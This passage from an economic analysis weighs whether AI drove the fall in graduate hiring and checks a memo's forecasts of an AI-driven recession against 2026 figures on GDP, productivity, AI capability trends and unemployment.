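The timing also raises doubt about whether AI caused the fall in hiring. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, when many technology companies had also hired more people than they needed. SIEPR cites two papers which find that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the rate rises and before ChatGPT. AEI's *Don’t Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) describes research with a similar result. That research also found that graduates with AI-related skills found jobs faster and earned more after ChatGPT appeared, which makes it harder to blame AI. Remote work is another possible cause, because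 juniors learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which makes them less worth hiring.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors added statistical controls for such influences. With those controls, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. This weakens their claim about 2022 but makes their claim about later years more believable, since few companies used AI in 2022 and it couldn't do much. High interest rates also explain the later years less well, because graduates' unemployment stayed high while the Fed cut rates in 2024 and 2025. A reasonable reading is that rates and over-hiring started the decline and AI has probably prolonged it, though nobody has measured by how much.

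Even a large effect on graduates would do little to start the memo's spiral, because a graduate who can't find a first job isn't cutting back from a $180,000 salary. The damage to her career may be serious, but restaurants and home builders would see little effect for years.

It is also hard to tell from one year's data which forecast is right. According to AEI, Goldman Sachs forecast in January, before the memo, that AI would displace 6–7% of workers over about a decade and raise unemployment by a little over half a percentage point at the peak. Goldman's worst case was a rise of 2.4 points, or about four million people, which is less than half the rise in the memo. A half-point rise spread over several years would barely show in the 2026 data.

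### What the boom added to GDP

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (9 November) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Including the extra spending that came from higher share prices, his estimate was about 0.6%. The first figure is small because most of the money goes to imports.

That is a problem for Albrecht's argument that data centers would absorb the income workers lose. On his figure of $28 trillion for annual US output, 0.6% is about $170 billion. The memo's fall in the labor share could leave a gap in consumer spending of $1.4 trillion, or $560 billion if owners are assumed to spend more. The boom has added roughly an eighth to a third of the amount needed to fill that gap, and half of that depends on share prices that were falling in December. There was no such gap in 2026,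 so the argument is still untested.

Citrini also wrote that output per hour would grow at rates last seen in the 1950s. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". A rough calculation is more favorable to Citrini's prediction. Employers had been adding about 86,000 jobs a month, or around 0.6% a year, so GDP growth of 4.3% would mean that output per job was rising at an annual rate of more than 3.5%. But GDP growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and this calculation can't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

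Experiments have found productivity gains from AI in particular jobs. In one large call center, an AI assistant helped customer support agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, with gains of 30% for novices and none for the most skilled. Similar gains would have to reach a large share of all work to show up in national productivity. SIEPR adds that productivity can fall at first, while a company pays to reorganize.

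### Faster AI, slower economy

AI models kept improving quickly. METR, an independent organization that tests them, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index, and the best score on that index had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was ahead of that trend and five points above the previous record.

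In 2026, AI progress sped up while unemployment fell slightly and white-collar openings rose. Rajan and Flight had predicted this kind of lag, and the year is the best evidence for them so far. One possible reason for the lag is that office work differs from what METR calls "well-specified tasks." A programming test states exactly what counts as success, whereas much of an office worker's day goes into finding out what a client or manager wants.

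People's own use of AI also lagged behind the memo. In Citrini's scenario, the typical American uses 400,000 tokens a day by March 2027, ten times as many as at the end of 2026, which implies about 40,000 a day then. In the spring, fewer than half of American workers used generative AI for their jobs at all, so the typical worker would have to use it heavily at home to reach that figure.

But the lag could end, and even Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario begins with a calm 2026. The year's figures are therefore strong evidence against Citrini's dates but only weak evidence against the idea that AI could eventually replace many professionals.

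### The dates still to come

The memo's remaining claims get harder to meet with each quiet month:

- February 2027: the ten-year yield reaches 3.2%. It would have to fall by 1.8 points in less than three months.
- April 2027: Mastercard reports that growth in purchases on its cards has slowed to 3.4%, and its managers mention AI agents that look for lower prices. This would be the first direct test of Citrini's claims about friction.
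- Second quarter of 2027: the economy is in recession, after two quarters of falling GDP. It was growing at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026.
- Third quarter of 2027: 487,000 people file new claims for unemployment benefits in a week. The memo calls this the highest number since April 2020, which is a slip, because weekly claims stayed well above that level for the rest of 2020.
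- June 2028: unemployment is 10.2%. From 4.0% in November 2026, it would have to rise by about a third of a point every month, or more than half a million people. In the recession of 2007–09 it rose by about five points in 22 months, which is a quarter of a point a month or slightly less.

A recession in 2027 wouldn't by itself prove Citrini right. Higher interest rates or expensive oil could cause one, as could a collapse in AI investment, which looked more plausible in December than it had in the summer. If AI investment collapsed, chipmakers and data center builders would cut back first. In the memo, they stay busy throughout, and payroll data show that the great majority of people filing new jobless claims are white-collar professionals. Who loses their jobs, and whether companies are still buying more AI at the time, will be a better test than the date of the recession.
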